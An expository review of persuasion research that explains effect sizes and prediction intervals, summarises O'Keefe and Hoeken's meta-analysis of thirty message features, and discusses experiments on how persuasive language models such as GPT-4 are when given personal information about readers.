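# Single message features, and content and strategy combined, in persuasion by people and AI

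## What persuasion experiments compare and how results are measured

Persuasion is the use of communication to change what other people believe, how they judge something, what they intend to do or what they do. *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (Druckman, 2022) uses Daniel O'Keefe's definition, which counts only intentional and successful efforts that leave the other person "some measure of freedom", and so rules out force. Druckman also includes changes of identity, and *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026), a paper on chatbots and social robots, includes changes of emotion. Most experiments measure belief, attitude (a general evaluation of some object), intention or behaviour.

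A typical experiment compares two versions of a text that differ in one respect, such as using a patient's story or statistics. Each version is shown to a different group, and researchers measure which group is persuaded more. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) concluded from 30 meta-analyses that the differences tend to be small. Vonschallen and colleagues infer from such findings that persuasion is better understood as several message characteristics and strategies working together. Whether that follows, for human persuaders or for AI systems, depends on what the experiments compared and on what "small" means on the scales researchers use.

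### Feature, content and strategy

Suppose a blood service writes to its mailing list to say that stocks are low, that a donation takes less than an hour, and that hospitals need blood every day. These claims are the letter's *content*. The *strategy* is the writer's plan for choosing, framing and ordering that material, such as opening with a patient's story and asking for a small commitment before asking for an appointment. A *message feature* is any one property that the writer could vary while holding the rest as constant as possible, such as the letter's length or whether it describes lives that donors save (gain framing) or lives lost when nobody donates (loss framing).

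A simple model of attitudes, which Druckman recommends, shows why both content and strategy could matter. It treats an attitude as a weighted sum, Σ vᵢwᵢ, where vᵢ is a person's evaluation of the object on attribute i, wᵢ is how much that attribute counts for the person, and the weights add up to 1. Take someone who rates giving blood at +8 for the good it does and −4 for the discomfort, and who weighs the two equally. The attitude is 2. If the letter convinces this reader that the needle hurts less than expected, and −4 becomes −2, the attitude rises to 3. If the letter contains no new fact but keeps the patient so firmly in view that the weights shift to 0.7 and 0.3, the attitude rises to 4.4. (The numbers are invented.)

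Message features need to be defined by the text itself. O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, points out that a 400-word letter is longer than a 200-word one even if readers don't notice. Researchers often define fear appeals, however, by how frightened readers become. A study that does this can show that frightened people comply more often, but it gives a writer little help in deciding what to put in the message. O'Keefe's example is an experiment on organ-donor cards in which the researchers varied a cue meant to arouse empathy, but analysed only the effect of the empathy. This suited their question about feelings but gave message designers almost no guidance.

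Researchers disagree about where to draw the lines between the three terms. Vonschallen and colleagues separate what an agent says from how it delivers it, but they count persuasion strategies such as scarcity and social proof (pointing to what other people do) as part of what it says. Druckman lists framing and narrative under message content. O'Keefe and Hoeken count the compliance technique of adding "but you are free" to a request as a message variation, alongside metaphor and speaking rate. The disagreement matters in practice because a writer can seldom change the strategy without changing the content. A patient's story includes facts about the patient that a table of statistics lacks, so if the story is more persuasive, those facts may be part of the reason.

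### Better than another message, or better than silence

An experiment that compares two versions of a letter measures a *relative effect*, the difference in persuasiveness between them. To measure an *absolute effect*, the change that a letter produces compared with no persuasion, the experiment also needs a control group that receives no letter or one on an unrelated subject.

Comparing two messages shows which one persuades more people, but measuring whether either one works requires a group that received no message. Suppose half of the people on a mailing list would agree to give blood without receiving a letter. Letter A, which uses statistics, raises the share to 60%, and letter B, which uses a story instead, raises it to 62%. Both letters work well, but the choice between statistics and a story matters little. Someone who saw only the two-point gap might conclude that letters hardly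 persuade anyone, a mistake that O'Keefe and Hoeken repeatedly warn against. If 70% would have agreed without a letter, the gap between the letters would be the same, but both would have put people off.

Reviews of the same subject can use different comparisons. Braddock and Dillard pooled experiments that compared a story with no message or an irrelevant one, while Shen, Sheer and Li pooled experiments that compared a story with a message in some other form. O'Keefe and Hoeken used Shen, Sheer and Li's data and left out Braddock and Dillard's, because learning that a story persuades more than no message doesn't help a writer who has already decided to send a letter.

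Argyle et al. (2025) compared four strategies for AI-written persuasion with a control group and with each other. All four changed attitudes relative to the control group, but messages customised to the reader and conversations in which the reader could reply were not much more persuasive than a single generic message. Comparing the strategies only with each other would therefore have missed most of the persuasive effect.

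Comparisons of AI with human persuaders are also relative. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference close to zero between human persuaders and large language models, the technology behind current chatbots. The difference would be close to zero whether both had persuaded nearly everyone or nobody.

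In persuasion research, "absolute" and "relative" describe what the experimenter compared the message with. Medical researchers use the words differently. The guideline *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* uses "absolute" for the difference between two rates and "relative" for their ratio, so letter A would have an absolute effect of ten percentage points and a relative effect of 1.2.

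### Percentage points, d and r

Percentage points are the simplest measure of an effect, but they only work for yes-or-no outcomes, which many experiments don't have. The studies in Hölbling and colleagues' analysis used five-point agreement scales, a 101-point scale and counts of people who complied. To compare such results, researchers convert each into a standardised *effect size*. A *meta-analysis* then averages the effect sizes from many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

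One common effect size, *d*, is the difference between the two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread. If it is 25 points on a 101-point scale, a *d* of 0.20 means a difference of five points. Hölbling and colleagues report an average *g* of 0.02, where *g* is *d* corrected for small samples.

The other common effect size, *r*, is the correlation between the version that people received and how they responded. It runs from −1 to 1. Zero means no difference between the versions, and the sign shows which of them did better. With groups of equal size, r converts to d by the formula

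d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

so that r = 0.10 gives 0.20 / √0.99, or about 0.20. Unequal groups need a different formula. If nine people receive one version for every person who receives the other, an r of 0.10 corresponds to a d of about 0.34. For this reason *General formulae for transforming Pearson's r to the scale of Cohen's d* includes a warning that the customary thresholds for a "small" or "medium" r can mislead when groups differ in size.

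Pearson's r, the ordinary correlation coefficient, also applies to a pair of yes-or-no variables, as *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables* explains. The blood letters therefore have effect sizes too, if each group has the same number of people:

| Comparison | Share who agree | Difference | r | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A against no letter | 60% and 50% | 10 points | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Letter B against no letter | 62% and 50% | 12 points | 0.12 | 0.24 |
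| Letter B against letter A | 62% and 60% | 2 points | 0.02 | 0.04 |

You can't tell from an r of 0.10 alone which kind of comparison produced it. Here it is the whole effect of letter A, but in research on message features it is usually the difference in effect between two letters.

Few people can picture a correlation of 0.10. Rosenthal and Rubin's binomial effect size display, one of several aids covered in *Utility of Alternative Effect Size Statistics*, turns r into two success rates, 50% plus half of r and 50% minus half of r. For r = 0.10, 55 of every hundred people who read the better letter agree, compared with 45 of every hundred who read the other letter. Trafimow (2015), in *The intelligibility of r or r2 as an effect size statistic*, starts from the same simplified case. He counts a match when someone reads the better letter and agrees, or reads the other letter and doesn't,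 and r is the share of matches minus the share of mismatches, here 55% minus 45%. Squaring r gives 0.01, or "one per cent of the variance", which sounds negligible. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* lists squaring among the misleading ways to describe an effect.

The 55-against-45 picture assumes that the outcome is yes or no, that half of the people receive each version, and that half of all the people end up agreeing. *Does Reviewing Lead to Better Learning and Decision Making?*, which uses the display for a classroom experiment, advises caution when the real figures are lopsided. For example, if only 5% of all readers give blood, an r of 0.10 means that about 7.2% donate after reading the better letter and 2.8% after reading the other. The gap is a little over four points instead of ten, but the better letter brings in about two and a half times as many donors.

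The choice of outcome also matters, though less for relative effects than one might expect. Druckman notes that behaviour does not always follow attitude; many people approve of giving blood but never do it. However, *Message Generalizations That Support Evidence-Based Persuasive Message Design* includes, among its five rules of evidence, treating attitude, intention and behaviour as equivalent when the question is which of two messages persuades better. O'Keefe had found, across 29 meta-analyses, that the average difference in persuasiveness between message types did not depend on which of these outcomes the experimenters measured. The rule applies only to differences between messages, and does not imply that a ten-point rise in approval of giving blood would produce a ten-point rise in donors.

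### The average effect and the next case

Experimenters usually write one example of each kind of message, such as one funny letter and one serious letter, and different teams write different pairs. A *random-effects* meta-analysis, the usual kind in this field, therefore assumes that each pair has its own true effect and estimates the average of those effects.

A *confidence interval* gives the range of plausible values for that average. If the 95% interval lies wholly above zero, the better version very probably does better on average. Whether it will win next time is a separate matter. For that a message designer needs a *prediction interval*, the range in which the effect in the next comparable study should fall. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives the usual formula:

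average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the uncertainty about the average, τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies, and t is a multiplier close to 2 when there are many studies. More experiments shrink SE, so with enough of them the confidence interval around almost any non-zero average will exclude zero. But they don't shrink τ, so if true effects differ widely from one pair of letters to another, the prediction interval stays wide however much data researchers collect.

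A prediction interval can be much wider than a confidence interval, as it is for humour. In 58 comparisons of humorous with non-humorous messages, O'Keefe and Hoeken calculate an average r of 0.119 in favour of humour, with a confidence interval from 0.060 to 0.178. The prediction interval runs from −0.300 to 0.500. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the serious version would be more persuasive in a little over a quarter of comparable cases. A writer who has to choose should still choose humour, but can't be sure it will work better.

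Prediction intervals also have weaknesses. They assume that true effects follow a bell curve, and with fewer than ten studies they are too imprecise to be of much use. They apply only to a new study "sufficiently similar" to the old ones, in the words of *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*. They also describe the likely range of the true effect for a new pair of messages, and the result measured in a small experiment will vary more widely.

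Many papers report a different statistic, I², the percentage of the variation between results that chance in sampling cannot account for. O'Keefe and Hoeken, following the statistician Michael Borenstein, explain that because I² is a proportion, it does not show how far apart the effects lie. Chance variation is tiny in very large experiments, so even modest real differences make up most of the total variation. Hölbling and colleagues report an I² of 76% and take it as a sign that persuasiveness depends strongly on context, which may be true but cannot be established from I² alone.

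When an effect varies, researchers look for a *moderator*, a condition that changes its size or direction. If a joke makes a message more persuasive to readers who care little about the subject but less persuasive to those who care a lot, then how much readers care is a moderator. An *interaction* is the difference between the combined effect of two things and the sum of their separate effects. If a story adds three points, a reminder that the reader is free to refuse adds four, and both together add ten, the interaction is three points.

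## The case that single message features make little difference

O'Keefe and Hoeken argue that a writer gains little by picking the version of a message that does better on average, and that the other version may well do better next time. As Hoeken explained in Utrecht University's *Is there a golden formula for designing the most persuasive message?*, the content is often more or less fixed, but someone still has to decide whether to spell out the conclusion, add pictures or humour, or name the advantages of acting instead of the disadvantages of not acting. Their argument concerns decisions like these. For thirty of them, he and O'Keefe found enough experiments to calculate an average difference and see how stable it was.

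### How O'Keefe and Hoeken chose the evidence

They searched six databases for meta-analyses of persuasion research up to November 2019, collected the individual results behind each one and converted them to r. They then recalculated the average, confidence interval and prediction interval the same way for each meta-analysis. Earlier summaries of the field had focused on averages and paid little attention to how widely results varied.

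O'Keefe and Hoeken used meta-analyses of experiments that compared two versions of a message differing in a specified property, and that measured belief, attitude, intention or behaviour. They required each meta-analysis to include at least ten results, and when several covered the same feature, they used the one with the most results.

O'Keefe and Hoeken left out reviews that compared a message with no message, such as Braddock and Dillard's. They also left out Tannenbaum and colleagues' review of fear appeals, which pooled comparisons of frightening messages with milder ones and comparisons of frightening messages with no message, so its average doesn't isolate the effect for either. Instead, they used a subset of results that White and Albarracín had separated out, which only compared stronger threats with weaker ones.

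O'Keefe and Hoeken also excluded meta-analyses of things outside the message, such as the credibility of its source. They excluded techniques in which one message prepares people for another, such as door-in-the-face, where the requester first asks for something so large that people refuse. They also left out communication campaigns, intervention programmes, studies of feelings such as guilt or anger, and data sets that counted the same participants more than once.

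After the exclusions, 30 meta-analyses remained, covering a total of 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. The exclusions make the results easier to interpret, but they also limit them to choices within a single message or request. The data don't cover who speaks, what the speaker asked for earlier or how a campaign develops over months, all of which are part of strategy in a broad sense.

### Small averages and wide intervals

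Seven of the thirty comparisons illustrate the range. A two-sided message discusses opposing arguments as well as its own, while a one-sided message leaves them out. The last column gives an estimate of how often the second version would persuade more people, calculated from the prediction intervals by assuming that true effects follow a bell curve.

| First version against second | Studies | Average r | 95% prediction interval | Cases where the second does better |
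|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided against one-sided | 107 | −0.002 | −0.277 to 0.273 | about 50% |
| Gain against loss framing | 165 | 0.016 | −0.149 to 0.180 | about 42% |
| Narrative against non-narrative | 34 | 0.067 | −0.107 to 0.237 | about 22% |
| Strong against weak threat | 48 | 0.100 | −0.396 to 0.551 | about 35% |
| Strong against weak arguments | 13 | 0.190 | −0.084 to 0.437 | about 8% |
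| More against less evidence | 31 | 0.225 | 0.040 to 0.395 | about 1% |
| Disrupt-then-reframe against reframe only | 14 | 0.287 | 0.225 to 0.347 | under 1% |

The median of the thirty features' average effects is 0.10, which is the gap between 55 and 45 people in a hundred. Twenty-two of the thirty averages differ significantly from zero, so most of these differences are real. They are also unlikely to be much larger than these averages, because the upper limits of the confidence intervals have a median of 0.16 and none exceeds 0.341.

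The second part of the argument is based on the prediction intervals, 28 of which include zero. The median limits are −0.16 and 0.37. If half of all readers agree, a writer who follows the research might do anywhere from 16 points worse to 37 points better than with the other version. As with humour, O'Keefe and Hoeken would advise choosing the version with the better average. Their results hardly changed when they looked only at particular audiences or kinds of message.

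Whether an interval includes zero is a coarse test, though. The interval is −0.008 to 0.346 for "but you are free" and −0.013 to 0.434 for telling potential donors that even a tiny contribution would help. By the same calculation as in the table, each technique would backfire in about 3% of comparable cases. Both are nevertheless included in the count of 28, as is gain framing, where following the average is only a little better than tossing a coin.

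Features with average effects near zero can also differ in how much their effects vary from case to case. Evidence from 165 studies with 50,780 participants makes it unlikely that either gain or loss framing has much of a general advantage, and the prediction interval suggests that the choice between them rarely matters much. Two-sided messages also have an average effect near zero, but their prediction interval is much wider. Discussing the other side's arguments may therefore help or hurt a good deal in a particular case, and the average can't be used to predict which.

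### The two exceptions

Disrupt-then-reframe is a sales script. The seller says something slightly odd and then, before the customer has worked it out, gives a reason to say yes. In the best-known version, someone selling cards door to door gives the price as 300 pennies, adds that this is three dollars, and says it's a bargain. Customers in the comparison group hear the ordinary price and the same remark about a bargain. The usual explanation is that the odd phrase distracts customers from thinking of reasons to refuse.

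The prediction interval for this technique is barely wider than the confidence interval, which runs from 0.230 to 0.341. This happens when results vary no more than they would by chance, as one might expect if experimenters keep repeating nearly the same script. Fourteen studies averaging 79 participants are not enough to rule out some real variation. But even if the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.1, the prediction interval would still be above zero, from about 0.06 to 0.49.

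The other exception, the amount of evidence, is harder to classify as a design feature, because adding evidence changes what the message says. The results come from a review Stiff published in 1986, so the experiments are all about forty years old or older. The size of the effect also depends on how much the two versions differed in their amount of evidence. A message with twenty facts should have a larger advantage over a message with two than a message with three would, and a writer can't tell from an average r which of these contrasts it describes. Experiments on AI persuaders have since measured something similar by counting the fact-checkable claims in a conversation.

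Content is also prominent near the top of the full list. Four of the nine largest averages belong to scripts for making a request: disrupt-then-reframe, "but you are free", the remark about tiny contributions, and "that's not all", in which a seller improves an offer before the customer has answered. The other five belong to variations in what a message claims and how well it supports those claims: the amount of evidence, the strength of the arguments, whether the message says the danger threatens the reader personally, whether it says the recommended action works, and whether it says the reader can carry it out. Changes in presentation mostly make less difference, averaging 0.070 for metaphor, 0.059 for rhetorical questions and 0.056 for adding pictures.

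The division between content and presentation is not clean. Whether to include opposing arguments is also a question of content, and its average effect is zero. Studies of argument strength have a different problem, because researchers often choose "strong" arguments by asking a separate group of readers which ones they find convincing. O'Keefe warns against this sort of definition by effect, since an argument that has convinced one group will probably convince the next. Even so, O'Keefe and Hoeken's case is stronger for the choices Hoeken described, where the content is settled and only its presentation is still to be decided, than for message variations in general.

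### Earlier and later reviews

Earlier reviewers had reached similar averages. O'Keefe and Hoeken cite Dillard, who in 1998 found a mean r of 0.18 across nine meta-analyses. In 2012, Weber and Popova extracted 206 effect sizes from meta-analyses and found a median of 0.11, and in 2018 Rains and colleagues reported a median of 0.13. This agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because the reviewers drew on much of the same research. For example, O'Keefe and Hoeken used meta-analyses of rhetorical questions and of intense language that appeared in the same book as Dillard's chapter.

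Reviewers' average effects for fear appeals differ a good deal. Bigsby (2022) reports that earlier syntheses found averages from d = 0.08 to d = 0.52, or roughly 0.04 to 0.25 in r. O'Keefe and Hoeken's figure of 0.100 for strong versus weak threats falls within that range. The range also includes Tannenbaum and colleagues' result, which combines different kinds of control group, so some of the disagreement probably comes from what reviewers compared the fear appeals with rather than the appeals themselves.

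The list of thirty features also has gaps. It has no row for matching messages to the audience's goals, needs or values, although adapting a message to the audience's culture comes close and has an average of 0.073. Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022) pooled 5,251 effect sizes from 702 experiments on such matching. They used a three-level meta-analysis, which allows for several results from the same experiment. O'Keefe and Hoeken excluded data sets with several results from the same participants or the same pair of messages, but a reviewer using the newer method could include them.

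### Missing studies and small samples

Researchers may be less likely to publish an experiment in which two messages did equally well. O'Keefe and Hoeken acknowledge that their averages could be too high for this reason. Such publication bias would strengthen the first half of their argument, since the true differences would be even smaller than the ones they report.

Publication bias could weaken the evidence that a feature's effect varies widely between studies. If journals accept striking results in either direction but not results near zero, the published effects will be more scattered than the true ones, and the prediction intervals will be too wide. This is most plausible for choices such as one-sided versus two-sided messages, where a clear advantage for either version would make an interesting paper.

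The bias probably affects the request scripts more than most other features, because their experiments are so small. The three smallest average samples among the thirty features are 52 participants for "that's not all", 79 for disrupt-then-reframe and 94 for the remark about tiny contributions, compared with an average of 244 for all the studies. With 79 participants, a result is statistically significant only if r is above about 0.22. If mainly significant results were published, an average of 0.287 could come from a considerably smaller true effect. The estimate for disrupt-then-reframe, one of the two exceptions, is therefore less secure than its narrow interval suggests.

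Small samples are a problem throughout the field. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculate that an experimenter needs 780 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an r of 0.10, but the median study in their data had 161, which gives only about a one in four chance. To reach significance, a study of that size has to find an r of at least about 0.155, which is about 1.5 times the typical average. Someone who knows the research only through individual successful experiments will therefore overestimate the effects of message features.

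Random error in small samples pushes results up as often as down, and a meta-analysis averages it out, so small samples don't explain the small average effects. The wide prediction intervals come mainly from differences in the true effects rather than from random error, although small studies make those differences harder to estimate. Small samples and this real variation together explain why one team so often fails to repeat another's finding. O'Keefe and Hoeken argue that such failures should be routine in this field and don't prove that the original effect was imaginary.

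### One message for each type

Researchers usually write one example of each kind of message. O'Keefe and Hoeken compare this to studying the difference between men and women by observing one man and one woman. If a gain-framed letter about giving blood is more persuasive than a loss-framed one, the reason may be the framing or a clumsy sentence in the loss-framed letter.

Pooling studies by different teams goes some way to correct this. It is also what *Message Generalizations That Support Evidence-Based Persuasive Message Design* recommends, with its call for replicated randomised trials and random-effects meta-analysis. But pooling does not reveal why the results vary. Each study's result can be broken down as

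result = average effect + effect of the setting + quirks of the message pair + chance

where the setting includes the audience and the topic. The prediction interval combines the setting with the quirks. Suppose that the setting makes true effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.09 and the quirks with one of 0.12. Together they give a τ of 0.15, since the squares add up. If every team had written twenty pairs of letters and averaged the results, the quirks would shrink to 0.12 / √20, or about 0.03, and τ would fall to 0.09. (The numbers are again invented.)

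A writer about to send one letter should go by the wider interval, because that letter will have its own quirks. The wider interval would mislead a researcher who wants to know whether stories in general work better for some audiences than for others, since much of the instability comes from particular texts rather than from storytelling. When someone sends thousands of different messages, such as a company whose AI system writes a new one for every reader, many of the quirks will cancel out, and the average effect becomes a better guide to the total result.

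O'Keefe and Hoeken therefore recommend multiple-message designs, in which each experiment includes several pairs of messages and the analysis treats them as a sample from a larger set. *Meer teksten, natuurlijk* (2016), a Dutch article whose title means "More texts, of course", endorses this advice but notes that researchers have little guidance on how many messages to use or what they should be like, while guidance on choosing participants is well developed.

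In 2022 Hoeken and O'Keefe asked again why some features give more variable results than others. They concluded that the variation is affected by what they call reconstructability, which is roughly how exactly a feature's definition determines what the two versions of a message must look like. For example, a writer has many more ways to make a message humorous than to add "but you are free" to a request.

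The prediction intervals from 2021 partly fit the idea that the effects of exactly specified features should vary less. The interval is 0.80 wide for humour and 0.95 for threat strength, against 0.35 for "but you are free", 0.33 for gain and loss framing and 0.32 for turning statements into rhetorical questions. Stories and speaking rate are exceptions. Stories give fairly consistent results (a width of 0.34) even though writers can tell them in many ways. Speaking rate looks easy to specify but has a width of 0.88, perhaps because "faster" means something different in each experiment.

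More exact definitions would make the research more useful, but they would not necessarily reveal larger effects. The interval for gain and loss framing, for example, is one of the narrowest, and it is centered close to zero. A feature that changes only a few words may give consistent results partly because it leaves the rest of the message nearly unchanged.

### Small effects on many people

O'Keefe and Hoeken do not claim that these choices are unimportant. A small effect can decide a close election, and small effects can add up over time or across a large population. If a million people were asked to give blood and about half agreed, the average r of 0.016 for gain framing would mean about 16,000 more donors.

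A large audience multiplies losses as well as gains. The prediction interval for gain framing runs from −0.149 to 0.180, so in a particular case the gain-framed letter might bring in 180,000 more donors than the loss-framed one, or 149,000 fewer. The figure of 16,000 is the average a blood service could expect if it made the same choice many times with different letters.

However, a sender with a long enough list doesn't have to rely on the published averages. An experimenter needs about 19,000 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 62%. A blood service with a million addresses can test both letters on that many people and send the better one to everybody else. A service with 5,000 addresses can't detect a difference that small, so the published averages are its best guide.

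## The case that features matter under the right conditions

An average near zero can hide effects that point in opposite directions. If loss framing gets more people to attend cancer screening and gain framing gets more people to use sunscreen, a meta-analysis that pools both topics will find little difference between the two framings. Many persuasion researchers expect message features to work like this. O'Keefe and Hoeken quote the economist Eva Vivalt's phrase for it, "interaction effects all the way down". If features do work this way, a writer needs to know which audiences and topics each one suits.

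### Argument strength and involvement

The best-known theory behind this view is the *elaboration likelihood model*, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. Elaboration means thinking about the arguments in a message. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, describe the model's two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people judge the arguments carefully and come up with questions and objections. On the peripheral route, they pay little attention and rely on cues, such as how expert the speaker seems. The central route should produce larger and longer-lasting changes. Which route people take depends on how motivated and able they are to think about the message. For example, a regular donor may read a blood service's letter closely, while someone who opens it on a crowded train may notice only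 the logo.

The model's main prediction is that argument quality matters more to people who are thinking hard than to people who aren't. Researchers often test this by varying involvement, meaning how much the subject affects or interests the reader. *Attitudes Toward Health Care Virtual Communities of Practice* applies this prediction to online groups for health workers.

An advertising experiment in *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* gives an idea of how large such an interaction can be. The experimenters first prompted some participants to care about accuracy and others to care about connection with people. They then promoted some qualities of a shower foam with strong arguments and others with weak ones. The accuracy group gave the strongly supported qualities an average rating of 6.71 and the weakly supported ones 4.10, a gap of 2.61 points. In the connection group, the ratings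 were 6.30 and 4.39, a gap of 1.91. The interaction is therefore 0.70 points, and it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.031). The readers' motives changed how much argument strength mattered, but strong arguments did much better in both groups, so a writer who knew nothing about those motives would still have been right to use them.

Christopher Carpenter tested the model's prediction in a meta-analysis. O'Keefe and Hoeken used 13 studies from it to calculate an average effect of 0.190 for strong over weak arguments, with a confidence interval from 0.109 to 0.268. That average doesn't separate involved readers from uninvolved ones. Their analysis of conditions, described below, can't settle whether argument strength matters more when involvement is high, because it covers only groups of at least ten results, and comparing two such groups would take at least 20.

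Argyle and colleagues included conversations in their experiments to raise elaboration directly. They expected six turns with GPT-4 to make people think harder than a single message would. The conversations had no clear advantage, which is evidence against using short chats to strengthen persuasion. But they kept argument quality similar across conditions, so they did not test whether it matters more to people who think harder.

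Talking with an AI system may also do little to make people think of objections. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others believed they were talking to a chatbot. Those who believed it was a chatbot argued back less and were more persuaded. Many people in Tomaino's pilot studies thought an AI system's position was fixed, which would give them little reason to argue with it.

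### Gains, losses and risk

Alexander Rothman and Peter Salovey predicted that loss framing would generally be more persuasive for encouraging people to detect disease, and gain framing for encouraging them to prevent it. They reasoned from prospect theory, which holds that people take more risks to avoid a loss than to obtain a gain. Having a mammogram is risky in the sense that it may reveal a tumour, while putting on sunscreen carries no such risk.

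Bartels and colleagues later suggested that whether gain or loss framing works better depends on how risky the behaviour seems to the person considering it. A woman who has had ten clear mammograms may expect the next one to be reassuring, while someone who distrusts vaccines may see a flu jab as a gamble. Under the revised theory, gain framing should be more persuasive to the woman and loss framing to the person who distrusts vaccines, the reverse of Rothman and Salovey's original prediction. It also covers behaviour that neither detects nor prevents disease in the reader, such as giving blood.

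O'Keefe and Hoeken say it is unclear how many studies are relevant to the revised theory, and that the evidence doesn't clearly support it. The revised theory is also harder to use than the original, because a writer knows whether a leaflet is about screening or sunscreen but has to ask or guess how risky each reader thinks the behaviour is.

The prediction interval for the 165 studies of framing implies that true effects vary between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.08, which limits how much a difference between topics could explain. If one condition, such as whether a message promotes detection or prevention, divided the studies into equal halves and accounted for all of this variation, gain framing would have an average advantage of about 0.10 in one half and loss framing an advantage of about 0.07 in the other. Even with a perfect rule for choosing between the frames, the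 choice would matter no more than a typical feature on the list.

A feature could have a larger effect under a rare condition. If only one study in ten met that condition, the average r in those studies could be as high as 0.26. Conditions could also make a larger difference for features whose results vary more. For strong versus weak threats, the same calculation with the studies split into equal halves gives an average r of about 0.34 in one half and −0.15 in the other. A writer would therefore gain a good deal from knowing when a strong threat works, for example whether it needs to come with advice that readers can follow.

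These limits apply only to conditions that differ from one study to another. If half of the people in every experiment see a behaviour as risky and half don't, each published result averages over both groups, and the prediction interval doesn't show the difference between them. Researchers can find that difference only by analysing the groups separately or varying the message according to the person.

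### O'Keefe and Hoeken's test of conditions

O'Keefe and Hoeken looked for such conditions in the same thirty meta-analyses. They used any category that the original reviewers had recorded about the messages or the audience, such as the kind of humour or the participants' sex, but left out features of the research, such as where a study was published. For every category with at least ten results, they calculated a new average and prediction interval. For example, they separately analysed the 14 "that's not all" results about buying a product, but not the four about giving time or money. They did the same for pairs of conditions, such as satirical messages shown to people with low involvement.

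| | No condition | One condition | Two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with enough results | 30 | 15 | 9 |
| Averages calculated | 30 | 93 | 214 |
| Median of the averages (r) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Median of the largest average for each feature (r) | – | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Prediction intervals that include zero | 93% | 97% | 99% |

The averages don't grow as the conditions become more specific, although they should if weak averages usually hid strong effects. The apparent fall from 0.10 to 0.06 is misleading because the columns cover different features, and the nine with enough results for two conditions had a median of only 0.07 before their results were divided by condition. Some of the rise from 93% to 99% is also expected, because an interval calculated from fewer studies tends to be wider.

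The fairest test of this view uses the conditions where each feature works best. For each feature, O'Keefe and Hoeken picked the condition with the largest average effect and compared it with the feature's overall average. The median improvement in r was 0.06 with one condition and 0.07 with two, for instance from 0.08 to 0.15. The real improvement is probably smaller, because the largest of several estimates tends to be one that chance has pushed upwards.

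The conditions with the largest effects had slightly wider prediction intervals than the same features had overall, so their effects were less reliable. When O'Keefe and Hoeken instead picked the conditions with the most consistent results, the median width of the intervals fell from 0.52 to 0.40 with one condition, but the average effects also became smaller. Stories are a typical example. They had a statistically significant advantage over other formats under six conditions. When people read the message in print, which was one of the six, the average advantage was 0.055 and the prediction interval went down to −0.127.

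O'Keefe and Hoeken raise an objection to their own argument. They could examine only conditions that a reviewer can easily code from a published report, such as the topic or the medium, but the ones that matter may be subtler, like perceived risk. Half of the thirty features didn't have enough results to examine even one condition, and 21 didn't have enough for two. Large and reliable effects might also appear only when three, four or six conditions hold at once.

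Researchers would need far more data to find out whether features matter under the right conditions. Four yes-or-no conditions produce sixteen combinations, and ten results for each would take 160 studies. Among the thirty features, only gain and loss framing has that many. A single experiment would need 195 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an r of 0.20 under one combination. To have the same chance in each of the sixteen, it would need 3,120 people, about twenty times the median sample in these studies. Even if such an experiment succeeded, a rule that requires four conditions would cover few of the messages people write.

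The analysis is therefore good evidence that dividing audiences and topics by their obvious characteristics does not reveal large, dependable effects, but it is much weaker evidence against effects that depend on what an individual reader values or fears.

### Matching the message to the person

A language model can write a different message for every reader, so a persuader no longer needs a rule that holds for a whole audience. The modern form of the view is that a message is more persuasive when it fits the recipient's personality, values or circumstances. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* gives the usual explanation, that a matched message seems more relevant and makes readers connect it with themselves. If that is right, the elaboration likelihood model suggests that they should also examine the message more closely, which would help good arguments and hurt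 bad ones.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found a gain from matching in an experiment with 900 people. Participants held ten-minute written debates against either another participant or GPT-4, on questions such as whether students should have to wear uniforms. Each debater argued a randomly assigned side. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

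When GPT-4 had the personal information, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people without it (confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Salvi and colleagues also express this result as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. Both figures combine the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving it the information. When GPT-4 didn't have the information, the odds were 21.9% higher than with a human opponent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives the gain from personalisation alone, about 49% in the odds (p = 0.04).

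To compare this gain with other message features, the odds ratio has to be converted to the same scale:

d = ln(1.49) × √3 / π ≈ 0.22

This corresponds to an r of about 0.11, close to the median of 0.10 for O'Keefe and Hoeken's thirty features. The conversion is rough and probably overstates the effect of personalisation, because the analysis had already adjusted for people's initial opinions. The estimate is also imprecise, since a p-value of 0.04 implies a confidence interval for r from barely above zero to about 0.21. With only 150 people debating each version of GPT-4, a difference would be significant only if the estimated r were at least about 0.11, so the true gain may well be smaller.

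Human debaters with the same information did no better than those without it. Salvi and colleagues point out that the debaters had only a few minutes to read it and work it into an argument.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that ChatGPT messages were more persuasive when matched to a person's personality, political orientation, moral values or regulatory focus (whether they care more about achieving gains or staying safe). Its four studies cover marketing, politics and health, and the outcomes include attitudes and intentions.

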